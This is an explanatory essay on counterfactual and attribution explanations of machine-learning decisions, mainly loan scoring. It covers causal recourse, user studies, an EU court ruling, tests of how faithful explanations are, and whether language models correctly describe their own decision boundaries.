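When the classifier returns 0.51 for an income of £45,000, it estimates how often people who already earned that much repaid their loans. Whether our refused applicant would have repaid depends on what she would do after her income rose. People on £45,000 may differ from her in other ways that help them repay, such as having relatives who could lend them money in a bad month, and a pay rise wouldn't give her those. The model-level claim that she would be approved therefore doesn't establish the domain-level claim that she would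 repay.

### Symptoms and causes

Changing a feature that is only an effect of the outcome can change the prediction, but it won't change the outcome. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, describe a fictional AI system that predicts whether an employee earns at least £30,000 a year, partly from whether the employee rents a penthouse. High earners are more likely to rent one because they can afford it, but renting one doesn't raise anybody's pay.

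Suppose 20% of people who earn at least £30,000 rent a penthouse, compared with 2% of those who earn less. Tom doesn't rent one, and a naive Bayes classifier gives him a 0.20 probability of earning at least £30,000. Changing that one feature multiplies his odds by 12.25 and raises the probability to 0.75. "If Tom had rented a penthouse, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000" is therefore a valid counterfactual. But actually renting a penthouse wouldn't change his salary, and he would have less money left each month.

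A feature can also predict an outcome because the two have a common cause. In SHAP's *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a model predicts that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This is probably because customers who depend on a product use it more and so find more bugs, and are also keener to keep it. Adding bugs to the software would therefore probably not increase renewals.

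*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* points out that one could, in theory, test a claim about the outcome directly by altering a real object to match the counterfactual and seeing whether its true class changes. This is rarely possible with medical images, because it would require altering a patient's anatomy.

### Interventions in a causal model

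Predicting what will happen when someone acts requires a causal model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model doesn't explain. An intervention, written do(X := a), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value a and leaves every other equation unchanged. Anything that depends on X then changes too, but the causes of X do not. If Tom rents a penthouse, his salary stays the same because the equation for salary doesn't include penthouses.

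Changing one input of a classifier is like intervening on every feature at once, setting one to a new value and holding all the others at their old ones. Karimi and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an applicant who has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank lends if this score is above zero:

salary + 5 × balance − 225,000

Her score is −25,000. If only her salary changes, she reaches the decision boundary at $100,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that

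balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for the background factors. Her present figures give U = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If we intervene to set her salary to $85,000, her balance becomes $28,000 and her score is 85,000 + 140,000 − 225,000 = 0. A rise of just over $10,000 would therefore get her the loan, and the $25,000 in the counterfactual explanation overshoots by a long way.

A recommended change can fall short if it has a side effect that counteracts it. Suppose someone can earn more only by moving to an expensive city, where the rent reduces her savings.

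| Change in balance for each extra $1 of salary | Balance at a salary of $100,000 | Score at that salary | Salary that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$0.30 | $32,500 | 37,500 | $85,000 |
| none | $25,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
| −$0.10 | $22,500 | −12,500 | $125,000 |
| −$0.25 | $18,750 | −31,250 | none |

The classifier is the same in every row, so the bank would give her the same explanation. In the last row, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to her score but the savings she loses subtract 1.25, so every pay rise leaves her further from getting the loan. Karimi and colleagues also describe farmers who might move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommended a higher site. But moving 100 metres higher lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which may leave the predicted yield unchanged.

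Karimi and colleagues prove that changing exactly the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work, in general, only if those features don't affect any others. In their example, the bank balance doesn't affect any other feature, so adding just over $5,000 to it would get the applicant her loan. They propose searching for the set of interventions that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input.

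This search depends on an accurate causal model. To predict the outcome for one person, Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are complete and that there are no hidden common causes. A bank will seldom know this much about its applicants. If our applicant saved only 10% of any pay rise, a salary of $85,000 would leave her score at −10,000 and the bank would refuse her again. The plain counterfactual of $100,000 would have been more than enough.

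### Getting approved and becoming able to repay

Even a perfect causal model of the features shows only whether the bank will approve an applicant after she acts, not whether she will repay. Suppose that half of a bank's borrowers are careful with money, and that having a savings account has no effect on repayment. Of the careful borrowers, 80% have an account and 90% repay. Of the others, 20% have an account and 50% repay.

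Overall, 82% of borrowers with an account repay, compared with 58% of those without one. A model whose only feature is the account will therefore predict 0.82 or 0.58, and if the bank lends above 0.75, an applicant without an account can get a loan by opening one. A careless applicant who does this raises her predicted probability of repaying from 0.58 to 0.82, but her real chance is still 0.50.

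If every applicant did this, the bank would lend to all of them and 70% would repay. A model retrained on those loans would predict 0.70 for anyone with an account, and the bank would then refuse everybody, including the careful applicants.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) proposes recommending only actions that improve the outcome itself. It compares this approach with plain counterfactuals and with causal recourse, which looks for interventions that change the prediction. In three scenarios where people could gain by gaming the predictor, plain counterfactuals and causal recourse almost never improved the true outcome, while the improvement-focused method reliably did. In a scenario about job applicants, the features included a university degree, which makes people better at the job, and indicators from GitHub, a code-sharing site, which don't. The improvement-focused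 method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. In a scenario where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse also led to improvement.

The improvement-focused recommendations took more effort, but they were more likely to still work after the model was refit. An applicant who needs money quickly might reasonably prefer an easier way to get approved, though a loan she can't repay could leave her worse off than a refusal. To recommend improvements, the bank would also have to know what causes repayment, which it doesn't need to know to predict repayment.

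### Assumptions that turn an explanation into advice

Barocas and colleagues list several assumptions behind using counterfactuals as advice. The first is that a change in a feature clearly corresponds to an action. "Two more years in your job" does, since the applicant only has to stay. "£15,000 more income" could mean overtime, a promotion or a new employer, and each would affect her other features differently. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. This helps when the side effects are known, but it requires causal knowledge, and one of the main attractions of their method is that it works without any.

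Counterfactual searches also assume that the training data show how hard one change is compared with another. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD, for example, treats typical differences in income and loan size as equally hard for everyone to achieve. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the counterfactuals preferred by 20 online workers matched those based on distance in 63.81% of cases. A second study gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days, and a model of how individuals weigh the options predicted their choices with 84.37% accuracy. These results favour asking applicants what they find difficult, as GAM Coach does.

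Even an applicant herself may misjudge how hard a change would be if she thinks only about the loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that changing a feature can affect other parts of a person's life. For example, a woman who works longer hours to raise her income may have to pay someone else to look after her mother.

Advice based on a counterfactual also depends on the model staying the same, because retraining can change the prediction for the suggested inputs. A bank could deal with this by promising to lend to anyone who, within a year, meets the conditions in its explanation. But if meeting those conditions changed only the prediction, the bank would be lending to people who were no more likely to repay than before.

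Because one refusal can have many explanations, a bank can choose which one to give. It might advise applicants to move their savings to an account it profits from when borrowing less would also have reversed the refusal. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives decision makers unchecked power. Requiring the bank to disclose more of the explanations would limit that power, but it would also reveal more of a model the bank may need to keep hidden.

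Most of these objections concern counterfactual explanations used as advice. Someone who wants to understand or contest a decision can use a counterfactual without knowing whether income causes repayment, but they may be misled if they infer from it that income does.

### What people conclude from counterfactuals

Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise Tom on how to increase his salary. For each of nine features, including his education, his sleep and whether he owned an office plant, people rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected it to be linked to a higher salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom change it. A control group heard nothing about an AI system. A second group heard that a system had predicted a salary below £30,000. A third group heard the same prediction and also received a counterfactual for each feature, such as that the system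 would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had kept a plant in his office.

People who saw the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups did (p < 0.001). Their ratings of the features as predictors were not significantly higher than those of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals had changed people's beliefs about causes. With about 30 people per group, the comparison of predictor ratings could have missed a modest difference. The effect was also small, with an η² of 0.03, meaning that the group people were in accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in answers.

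A second experiment with 271 people found the same pattern and tested a warning. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes a higher salary. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note weakened their recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. But Tešić and Hahn's figures also show that these warned participants still recommended the changes more strongly than the control groups, who had not heard of the AI system (p = 0.002 or less).

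Giving people more explanations may not correct a misunderstanding. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw feature attributions, counterfactuals and curves showing how the prediction changed with one feature. They generally understood the information in an explanation, but when it didn't answer their question, they often made up an answer without realizing it. Neither a dashboard with all the explanations nor an ordinary chatbot reliably corrected this.

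Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation can't support a person's conclusion, explains why, and offers another explanation that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. That study used only the attributions and the curves, so it is indirect evidence about counterfactuals. An earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), found that participants understood counterfactuals less well than feature attributions but were also less likely to read too much into them.

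People may also find counterfactuals more useful than they are. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* compared them with causal explanations, such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved", in four experiments with 731 people. Participants judged the counterfactuals more helpful but were no better at predicting the AI's decisions with them. The counterfactuals did make participants' own decisions more accurate. A more recent experiment, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), asked participants to estimate both the true price of a house and the AI's prediction of it. It did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for ordinary counterfactuals.

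Counterfactuals about outcomes can change people's decisions. The review *Imaginative Thought* describes experiments in which an AI system recommended a programme and told people that, in previous cases, the outcome would have been worse under the alternative. Between a third and nearly half of participants switched to the system's choice. Telling them instead that the outcome had been good because of the recommended programme did not seem to have this effect. A predictive model alone could not justify the claim that the outcome would have been worse, because rerunning it with a different programme would only produce a different prediction.

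Most of these participants were judging imaginary cases. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used a model to predict which job seekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also received SHAP attributions. Wan and colleagues found that the attributions could draw a counsellor's attention to a feature that conflicted with their beliefs and away from other relevant features. This led them to overestimate the feature's causal role and could make their decisions worse.

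### What the EU's highest court said

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-203/22, concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

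The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court ruled in February 2025 that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. For profiling like CK's, the Court said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result".

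Such a statement is a counterfactual about the automated assessment. It can support the claim that CK would have received a different score, but not that she would have been more likely to pay her phone bill. This fits the Court's stated purpose for the right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. If a different address would have produced a better score, CK could object to the use of her address without having to show whether moving house makes people more reliable.

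Under the judgment, the national court decides whether an explanation of this kind is enough, and a single sparse counterfactual might not be. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the process used, and a counterfactual that changes only income leaves out the rest. The counterfactual must also come from the process that produced the decision. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the score it reported to her didn't match the assessment that led to the refusal. A counterfactual calculated from the reported score could have been valid for that score without helping to explain why she didn't get the contract.

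## Tests of whether explanations match the model

Testing an explanation requires either a correct explanation to compare it with or new inputs on which to check what it implies. Checking whether a counterfactual is valid takes only one run of the classifier. An attribution such as "your income lowered your predicted probability of repayment by 0.20" is harder to test, because most classifiers can't make a prediction for someone whose income is unknown.

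### Artificial data with a known answer

Researchers can get correct explanations to test a method against by generating artificial data. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko tested EXPLAIN, their method of hiding one feature at a time, on five artificial problems for which they knew how each feature affected the class. Each problem suited one of five kinds of classifier. For example, naive Bayes does best when the features are independent within each class. For each problem, they trained all five kinds of classifier on 1,000 cases, explained the predictions for another 1,000, and measured the distance between EXPLAIN's explanations and the correct ones.

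| Classifier | Distance from the correct explanation on the problem that suits it |
|---|---|
| decision tree | 0.01 |
| support vector machine | 0.04 |
| naive Bayes | 0.06 |
| nearest neighbour | 0.08 |
| neural network | 0.16 |

On every problem, the best-suited classifier had the smallest distance of the five. This fits Robnik-Šikonja's observation that more accurate models tend to yield better explanations.

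However, the correct explanations in this experiment describe the data, and a classifier may have learned something else. Suppose only income affects repayment in an artificial problem, and the correct contributions for one applicant are 0.40 for income and zero for postcode. By coincidence, postcode also predicts repayment in the training cases, so the classifier uses both features. Income actually contributes 0.25 to its prediction, and postcode contributes 0.15. Here are two explanations of that prediction.

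| Explanation | Income | Postcode | Distance from the truth about the data | Distance from the truth about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Explanation A is exactly right about the classifier, but B would score higher in the experiment. A program could produce B from the data without querying the classifier, and it would get a perfect score for any classifier.

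A large distance can therefore come from the model or from the explanation method. The neural network's distance of 0.16 could mean that the network learned its problem imperfectly, that EXPLAIN described the network badly, or both. Some distance is also unavoidable with 1,000 training cases. If 500 of them belong to one class and the true frequency of a feature value in that class is 80%, naive Bayes's estimate of that frequency will typically be off by nearly two percentage points.

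A small distance is better evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. The decision tree's distance was 0.01, which an unfaithful explanation could reach only if EXPLAIN's errors almost exactly cancelled the tree's. The distances also varied between classifiers on the same problem, which would not happen if EXPLAIN ignored the classifier.

In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection to artificial data in general: nothing guarantees that a model has learned the relationship its developers built into the data. They add that artificial datasets tend to be simpler than real ones, so a method's failure on them doesn't show that it will fail elsewhere.

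### Additive models as a source of correct answers

Rahnama and colleagues take the correct explanation from the trained model. If the model is additive, they can read off each feature's term, which they call a model-intrinsic additive score. If the model has wrongly learned to use postcode, the correct explanation includes the postcode term. The test can also use real data, because nobody needs to know how the features affect the actual outcome.

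One of the models they used was Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that each numerical feature follows a bell curve within each class. A feature's term is still the logarithm of a ratio, but the ratio compares the heights of the two curves at the feature's value. Suppose that incomes average £40,000 among people who repaid and £30,000 among people who defaulted, with a standard deviation of £10,000 in both groups. For an applicant who earns £45,000, the term for income is

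(45 − 30)² / (2 · 10²) − (45 − 40)² / (2 · 10²) = 1.125 − 0.125 = 1.0

so her income adds 1.0 to her log-odds of repaying.

An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), covered 20 datasets, and the later one covers 40. The team trained linear regressions to predict quantities, and logistic regressions and Gaussian naive Bayes models to predict classes. They then compared the correct scores with the scores from LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which all treat the model as a black box. LPI replaces one feature's value with its values from other cases in the data and averages the change in the output. This is close to EXPLAIN's prediction difference with the sign reversed, except that for classifiers the team applied LPI to the log-odds.

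LIME and SHAP passed the test on linear regression. On logistic regression and naive Bayes, LIME, SHAP and LPI all frequently failed. LIME and SHAP were more accurate than LPI overall, but LPI was more accurate than both on some of the classification datasets.

These failures are surprising, since LIME and SHAP produce additive explanations and the models are additive. A difference in scale may partly explain them. Rahnama and colleagues describe LIME and SHAP as dividing up a predicted probability, but the terms of these classifiers add up to the log-odds. For an applicant with log-odds of 5, the predicted probability is 0.993, and a change that adds 1 to her log-odds raises it by only 0.004. A straight line fitted to probabilities in that region would be almost flat, even if the feature had a large term.

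The way SHAP estimates Shapley values may also matter. The version that failed in Rahnama's *Evaluating local explanations with MIAS* was KernelSHAP, which approximates the values by sampling. When Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé calculated exact Shapley values for naive Bayes on the log-odds scale, the values ranked the features almost exactly as the model's own terms did. They used different datasets and a different version of naive Bayes, but their result suggests that the fault isn't in Shapley's formula.

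Even when a model's terms are known exactly, a feature's contribution depends on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.06 to the log-odds for every £1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the income term is +1.8, but compared with an applicant on the average income of £40,000, her income lowers the log-odds by 0.6. Both figures are correct, but a test that uses one as the reference would give a lower score to a method that reports the other. Rescaling the data so that every feature averages zero makes the two figures agree. Rahnama and colleagues found that how they prepared the data affected the accuracy of the explanations, and the baseline may be one reason.

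Other researchers had suggested that explanations become less accurate when features are categorical or correlated, or when the model predicts poorly. Rahnama and colleagues found that all of these factors could matter, as could the number of samples the explanation method drew and the measure used to compare the two sets of scores. The size of each effect depended heavily on the type of model and the explanation method, so there is no simple rule for when to trust LIME or SHAP.

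The study also casts doubt on a common way to test explanations of models whose correct explanation is unknown. In a deletion test, researchers replace the explanation's highest-ranked features with baseline values and count a large change in the prediction as a success. Rahnama and colleagues compared the results of these tests with the correct scores and found that the most accurate explanations did not necessarily do best. They point out that replacing several features at once can create an unrealistic input or even an adversarial example. Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids this problem, but researchers are then testing a different model.

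### Does success carry over to models with interactions?

Rahnama and colleagues present their test as a sanity check, arguing that a method that can't explain a simple model can't be trusted with a complicated one. But a method that explains a simple model correctly can still fail on a more complicated one. On an additive model, hiding one feature at a time and measuring the change in log-odds gives each feature's exact contribution relative to the average, but on "1 OR 1" the same procedure assigns zero to both inputs.

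Tests on models with interactions also lack an agreed correct answer. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) explains that if part of a model is not additive, no single additive explanation describes it perfectly. Someone has to decide how to divide the joint effect between the features, and a method that divides it differently isn't necessarily wrong about the model.

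*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* tests LIME, SHAP and three other methods against correct answers derived from each model's additive structure. The models include mathematical formulas, neural networks and generalised additive models, and the tests cover thousands of artificial tasks and several real ones. Every method eventually failed to attribute feature importance correctly.

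Additive models can also expose the opposite mistake, in which a method reports interactions that don't exist. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) tested iBreakDown, a method that looks for interactions and includes them in its explanations, on additive models, and it still reported interactions. Such a test has to state its scale, because a classifier that is additive in log-odds has real interactions in its predicted probabilities.

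### How far the predicted boundary is from the real one

An explainer can test an explanation of any classifier by using it to make a prediction, then checking that prediction with a few queries to the classifier. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, use the explanation to predict how far a feature would have to change to alter the decision.

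Their method, CLEAR, changes one feature in small steps, keeping the others fixed, until the classifier switches class. This gives the real distance to the boundary. It then fits a regression to the classifier's predictions near the case and uses the regression to estimate the same distance. The fidelity error is the gap between the two:

fidelity error = | estimated change − real change |

In their example, a neural network gave a woman a 0.69 probability of having diabetes. With her other details fixed, the regression for her log-odds was

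−0.04 + 1.73·G − 0.31·G²

where G is her glucose level on a rescaled measure. (The paper also prints this equation with a plus sign before the last term, but only the minus sign gives 0.69.) Her level was 0.537. According to the regression, the prediction would cross 0.5 at a level of 0.025, a change of −0.512. The network itself needed a change of −0.557, so the fidelity error was 0.045.

That error is small, but a counterfactual based on the regression would have been invalid, because the network would still have predicted diabetes at a glucose level of 0.025. The fidelity error ignores the direction of a mistake, which matters to someone who acts on the explanation. For the refused loan applicant whose boundary was at £44,167, estimates of £43,167 and £45,167 would both be wrong by £1,000, but the bank would refuse her at £43,167 and lend to her at £45,167.

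White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME on 100 cases from each of five datasets, repeating each experiment 20 times. The classifier was a support vector machine for the iris data and a neural network for the others. The table gives the percentage of estimates with a fidelity error below 0.25.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, with the real boundary points added to its regression |
|---|---|---|---|
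| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris (flowers) | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column is not a fair test because CLEAR fitted the regression to the real boundary points it had found, with ten times the normal weight, and then measured how well the regression predicted those same points. The middle column is a better guide to how CLEAR would do on changes the regression wasn't fitted to. In that column, CLEAR still beat LIME by 27 to 54 percentage points, although more than half of its estimates on the credit data missed the threshold.

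White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME's inventors did not design it to find decision boundaries. LIME gives most weight to points close to the case, and the boundary may be some distance away. But a person who uses LIME's weights to decide how much to change an input would rely on the estimates that failed here.

The usual regression statistics didn't reveal the problem. A regression can fit most of the points around a case and still be wrong about the few near the boundary. On the credit data, LIME's regressions had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7, meaning they accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in the network's predictions. They also classified over 94% of the test cases correctly, but only 12% of their boundary estimates were accurate. In one run on the income data, CLEAR's own regressions had an average R² of 0.97 and classified 98% of cases correctly, yet only 59%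 of the estimates were within the threshold.

Accurate explanations were also longer. On the income data, CLEAR's score rose from 35% to 80% when its regression could have 14 terms instead of eight. Some of those terms were squares or products of features, which a loan applicant would find hard to interpret.

The measure covers only changes to one feature at a time, and the percentages leave out features for which no single change within the normal range alters the decision. If a bank refuses an applicant because of both a past default and a large debt, and changing either one alone would not reverse the decision, the measure would leave out both features. A regression that wrongly described them as irrelevant would therefore not get a lower score.

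### Using an explanation to predict the model

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict the model's output on a changed input. The input has to be changed because someone who has seen the decision on the original input can repeat it. The test also needs a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation, since people can often guess without it that a higher income helps a loan applicant. Researchers use the same test on explanations that language models give of their own decisions.

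Studies with people are expensive, so Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a machine-learning model to take the participant's place. In their version of the test, this model receives an input, the classifier's prediction and an explanation, and predicts whether the output would increase if a particular feature increased. Each question can come from a different classifier, so the model can't succeed by memorising how one classifier behaves. If it does badly on new questions after training, the explanation probably doesn't contain the answer.

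Chen and colleagues found that when the trained model's scores differed greatly between two explanations, people's scores showed a similar gap. They recommend using the model to choose which explanations to test on people, and warn that small differences in its scores may not carry over. A trained model can find a pattern in a list of numbers that a person would never notice, and it doesn't have a person's biases.

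*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examined whether written explanations pass this test. Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to turn SHAP values into prose for people who find the numbers hard to read. Such texts had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity in the same group's earlier work, but the group had not checked whether they helped anyone do anything.

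The texts explained a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, Lukassen and colleagues changed the three features with the largest SHAP values. They raised or lowered earlier weeks' use by 25%, moved the date by 13 weeks or added two holidays. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then predicted whether the new forecast would be higher than, lower than or within 5% of the original.

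| What the judges saw | Judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| features and SHAP values | 120 | 53.3% |
| features, SHAP values and a written explanation | 240 | 57.9% |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The odds of a correct answer were 1.37 times as high with the text (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 2.37). The experiment didn't show that the texts helped, but it was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

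Lukassen and colleagues point out that both groups did better than the 33.3% expected from random guessing. That is a weak baseline, because the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks and a judge who always answered "higher" would have been right 46.7% of the time. Every judge saw the SHAP values, so the experiment shows only what the prose added, not whether the SHAP values themselves helped.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the text added little because SHAP values already contain the information about direction. White and d'Avila Garcez disagree, arguing that Shapley values can't be used to estimate the effect of changing a numerical feature by a given amount. For example, the hypothetical lending model favours people with two to four years in their job. An applicant with four years would get a positive Shapley value for this feature because four years is better than average, but a fifth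 year would lower her score.

Other experiments in the study suggest that the texts affected confidence more than accuracy. When the judges estimated the size of a forecast's error, a text about the right week raised their average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. A text about a different week raised it to 3.90, though this rise narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

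In the last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered the inputs so that past electricity use looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a text and 15% with one. On unaltered inputs, the text raised their accuracy from 95.0% to 98.3%. In both cases, the text made them more likely to answer "reliable". The texts accurately described how the model had used the altered inputs, so an explanation can match the model and still make a bad prediction harder to notice.

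The judges were fairly old language models, so these results are only indirect evidence about people. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible to fluent text, but they haven't tested this.

### When reasonable tests disagree

Suppose a bank tries several explanation methods and wants to use the most faithful one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the answer can depend on which test the bank chooses. They compare three established tests of attributions:

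- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in score that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the top-ranked features are removed. Higher is better.

The example has four yes-or-no features, all "yes", and a score of 20. Changing each feature alone to "no" lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The results below compare three explanations. The infidelity test uses single-feature changes, and the other tests use the top two features.

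| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation wins one test. The one that is exactly right about every single change comes last on both of the others.

Interactions between features cause this reversal. Feature 1 has by far the largest effect when the other three are present, but the score is only 1 with just features 1 and 2 present, compared with 6 with just features 3 and 4. In an additive model, the exactly correct attributions would come first, or tie for first, on all three tests. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always rank two sets of the same size the same way, because removing a set lowers the score by exactly what that set adds on its own. Checks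 on additive models therefore can't reveal this kind of conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues describe every such test with three components:

Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines which changed inputs to run as comparisons. The assessment ℓ determines what counts as a good result for each comparison ω, and the aggregation A combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Eight published tests have been rewritten in this form, with proofs that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

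The comprehensiveness and AOPC tests both rate an explanation higher when removing its top-ranked features lowers the model's score. Comprehensiveness removes one set of these features, while AOPC removes them in stages and averages the falls in the score. Another test, PGI, changes the top-ranked features at random and counts a change in the score in either direction, so a feature can improve the explanation's rating even if changing it raises the model's score.

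Some researchers have concluded from such disagreements that certain tests are too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that the tests often check different claims. An explanation that only lists features 1 and 2 as important could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so evaluators have to decide which claim is meant before choosing a test.

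Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses a score built for the purpose, so it shows that reversals are possible but not how common they are. Their view is also harder to defend when a test gives odd results because it has created unrealistic inputs, and they accept that some disagreement comes from measurement error. Their analysis covers attributions and selected sets of features, and mentions counterfactuals only as a possible extension. A counterfactual leaves less room for such disagreement about validity, because it specifies which input to run and which class to expect.

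Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to credit refusals in the United States, where lenders must by law give applicants the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values that divides up the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualified, because the refusal notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short. The bank's method allows this, but its published example uses a much stronger applicant.

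Knowing the purpose of the notice helps less in deciding how to treat interactions between factors. In one example, a short credit history and high credit utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent applications for credit add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so each gets 2, and a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would remove the whole 4. If the lender had the applicant's utilisation wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

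Ranking the factors by what each would achieve alone doesn't solve the problem either, as the totals for each pair show.

| How the lender chooses two reasons | Reasons in the notice | Fall in log-odds of default if she corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| largest Shapley values | missed payments, recent applications | 5.5 |
| largest effect when corrected alone | short history, high utilisation | 4 |
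| largest joint effect | missed payments, and either short history or high utilisation | 7 |

If she needed a fall of 6 to get the loan, she could correct everything in either of the first two notices and the lender would still refuse her.

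## Language models that give counterfactuals for their own decisions

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model recommends refusing our applicant. The bank could search for a counterfactual by varying her income and rerunning the model until the recommendation changes. It could also ask the model what would have changed its recommendation. The model might reply, "If her income had been £45,000, I would have recommended approval."

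That reply is a claim about what the model would do, and it may be false. It reads like the result of a search, but nobody has run the model on an income of £45,000. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model generates explanations by the same process as its answers, without information about how it reached those answers. To check the claim, someone has to enter the changed application and see what the model recommends. They should do this in a new conversation, because the earlier answer and explanation could influence the result.

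### Tasks small enough to map completely

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked the counterfactuals that models gave for their own decisions, using tasks small enough to run each model on every possible input. One task gave a person's age and level of education and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 (1,920 possible inputs). Another gave a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and asked whether it cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 inputs). The third gave a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol and asked about heart disease (1,936 inputs). The seven models were Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

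Once a model had classified every input, the team could look up whether a counterfactual it named was valid and which valid one was nearest. They used the Gower distance (the average change as a share of each feature's range) and defined the excess distance of a counterfactual as

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual the model names and x* is the nearest input that really changes its answer. An excess distance of 0 means that no valid counterfactual is closer. The maximum of 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data.

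Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors is worth less than $1.5 million, and the nearest counterfactual is the same house with 4,500 square feet, at a distance of 0.04. If the model instead gives a house with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess distance is 0.60. This is the largest house in the data, and o3 gave it in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price above $1.5 million.

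### Too far or not far enough

The team used two prompts to ask for counterfactuals. In one, they asked only for a revised input that would change the model's answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision, just across the model's decision boundary, and explained how to calculate the distance.
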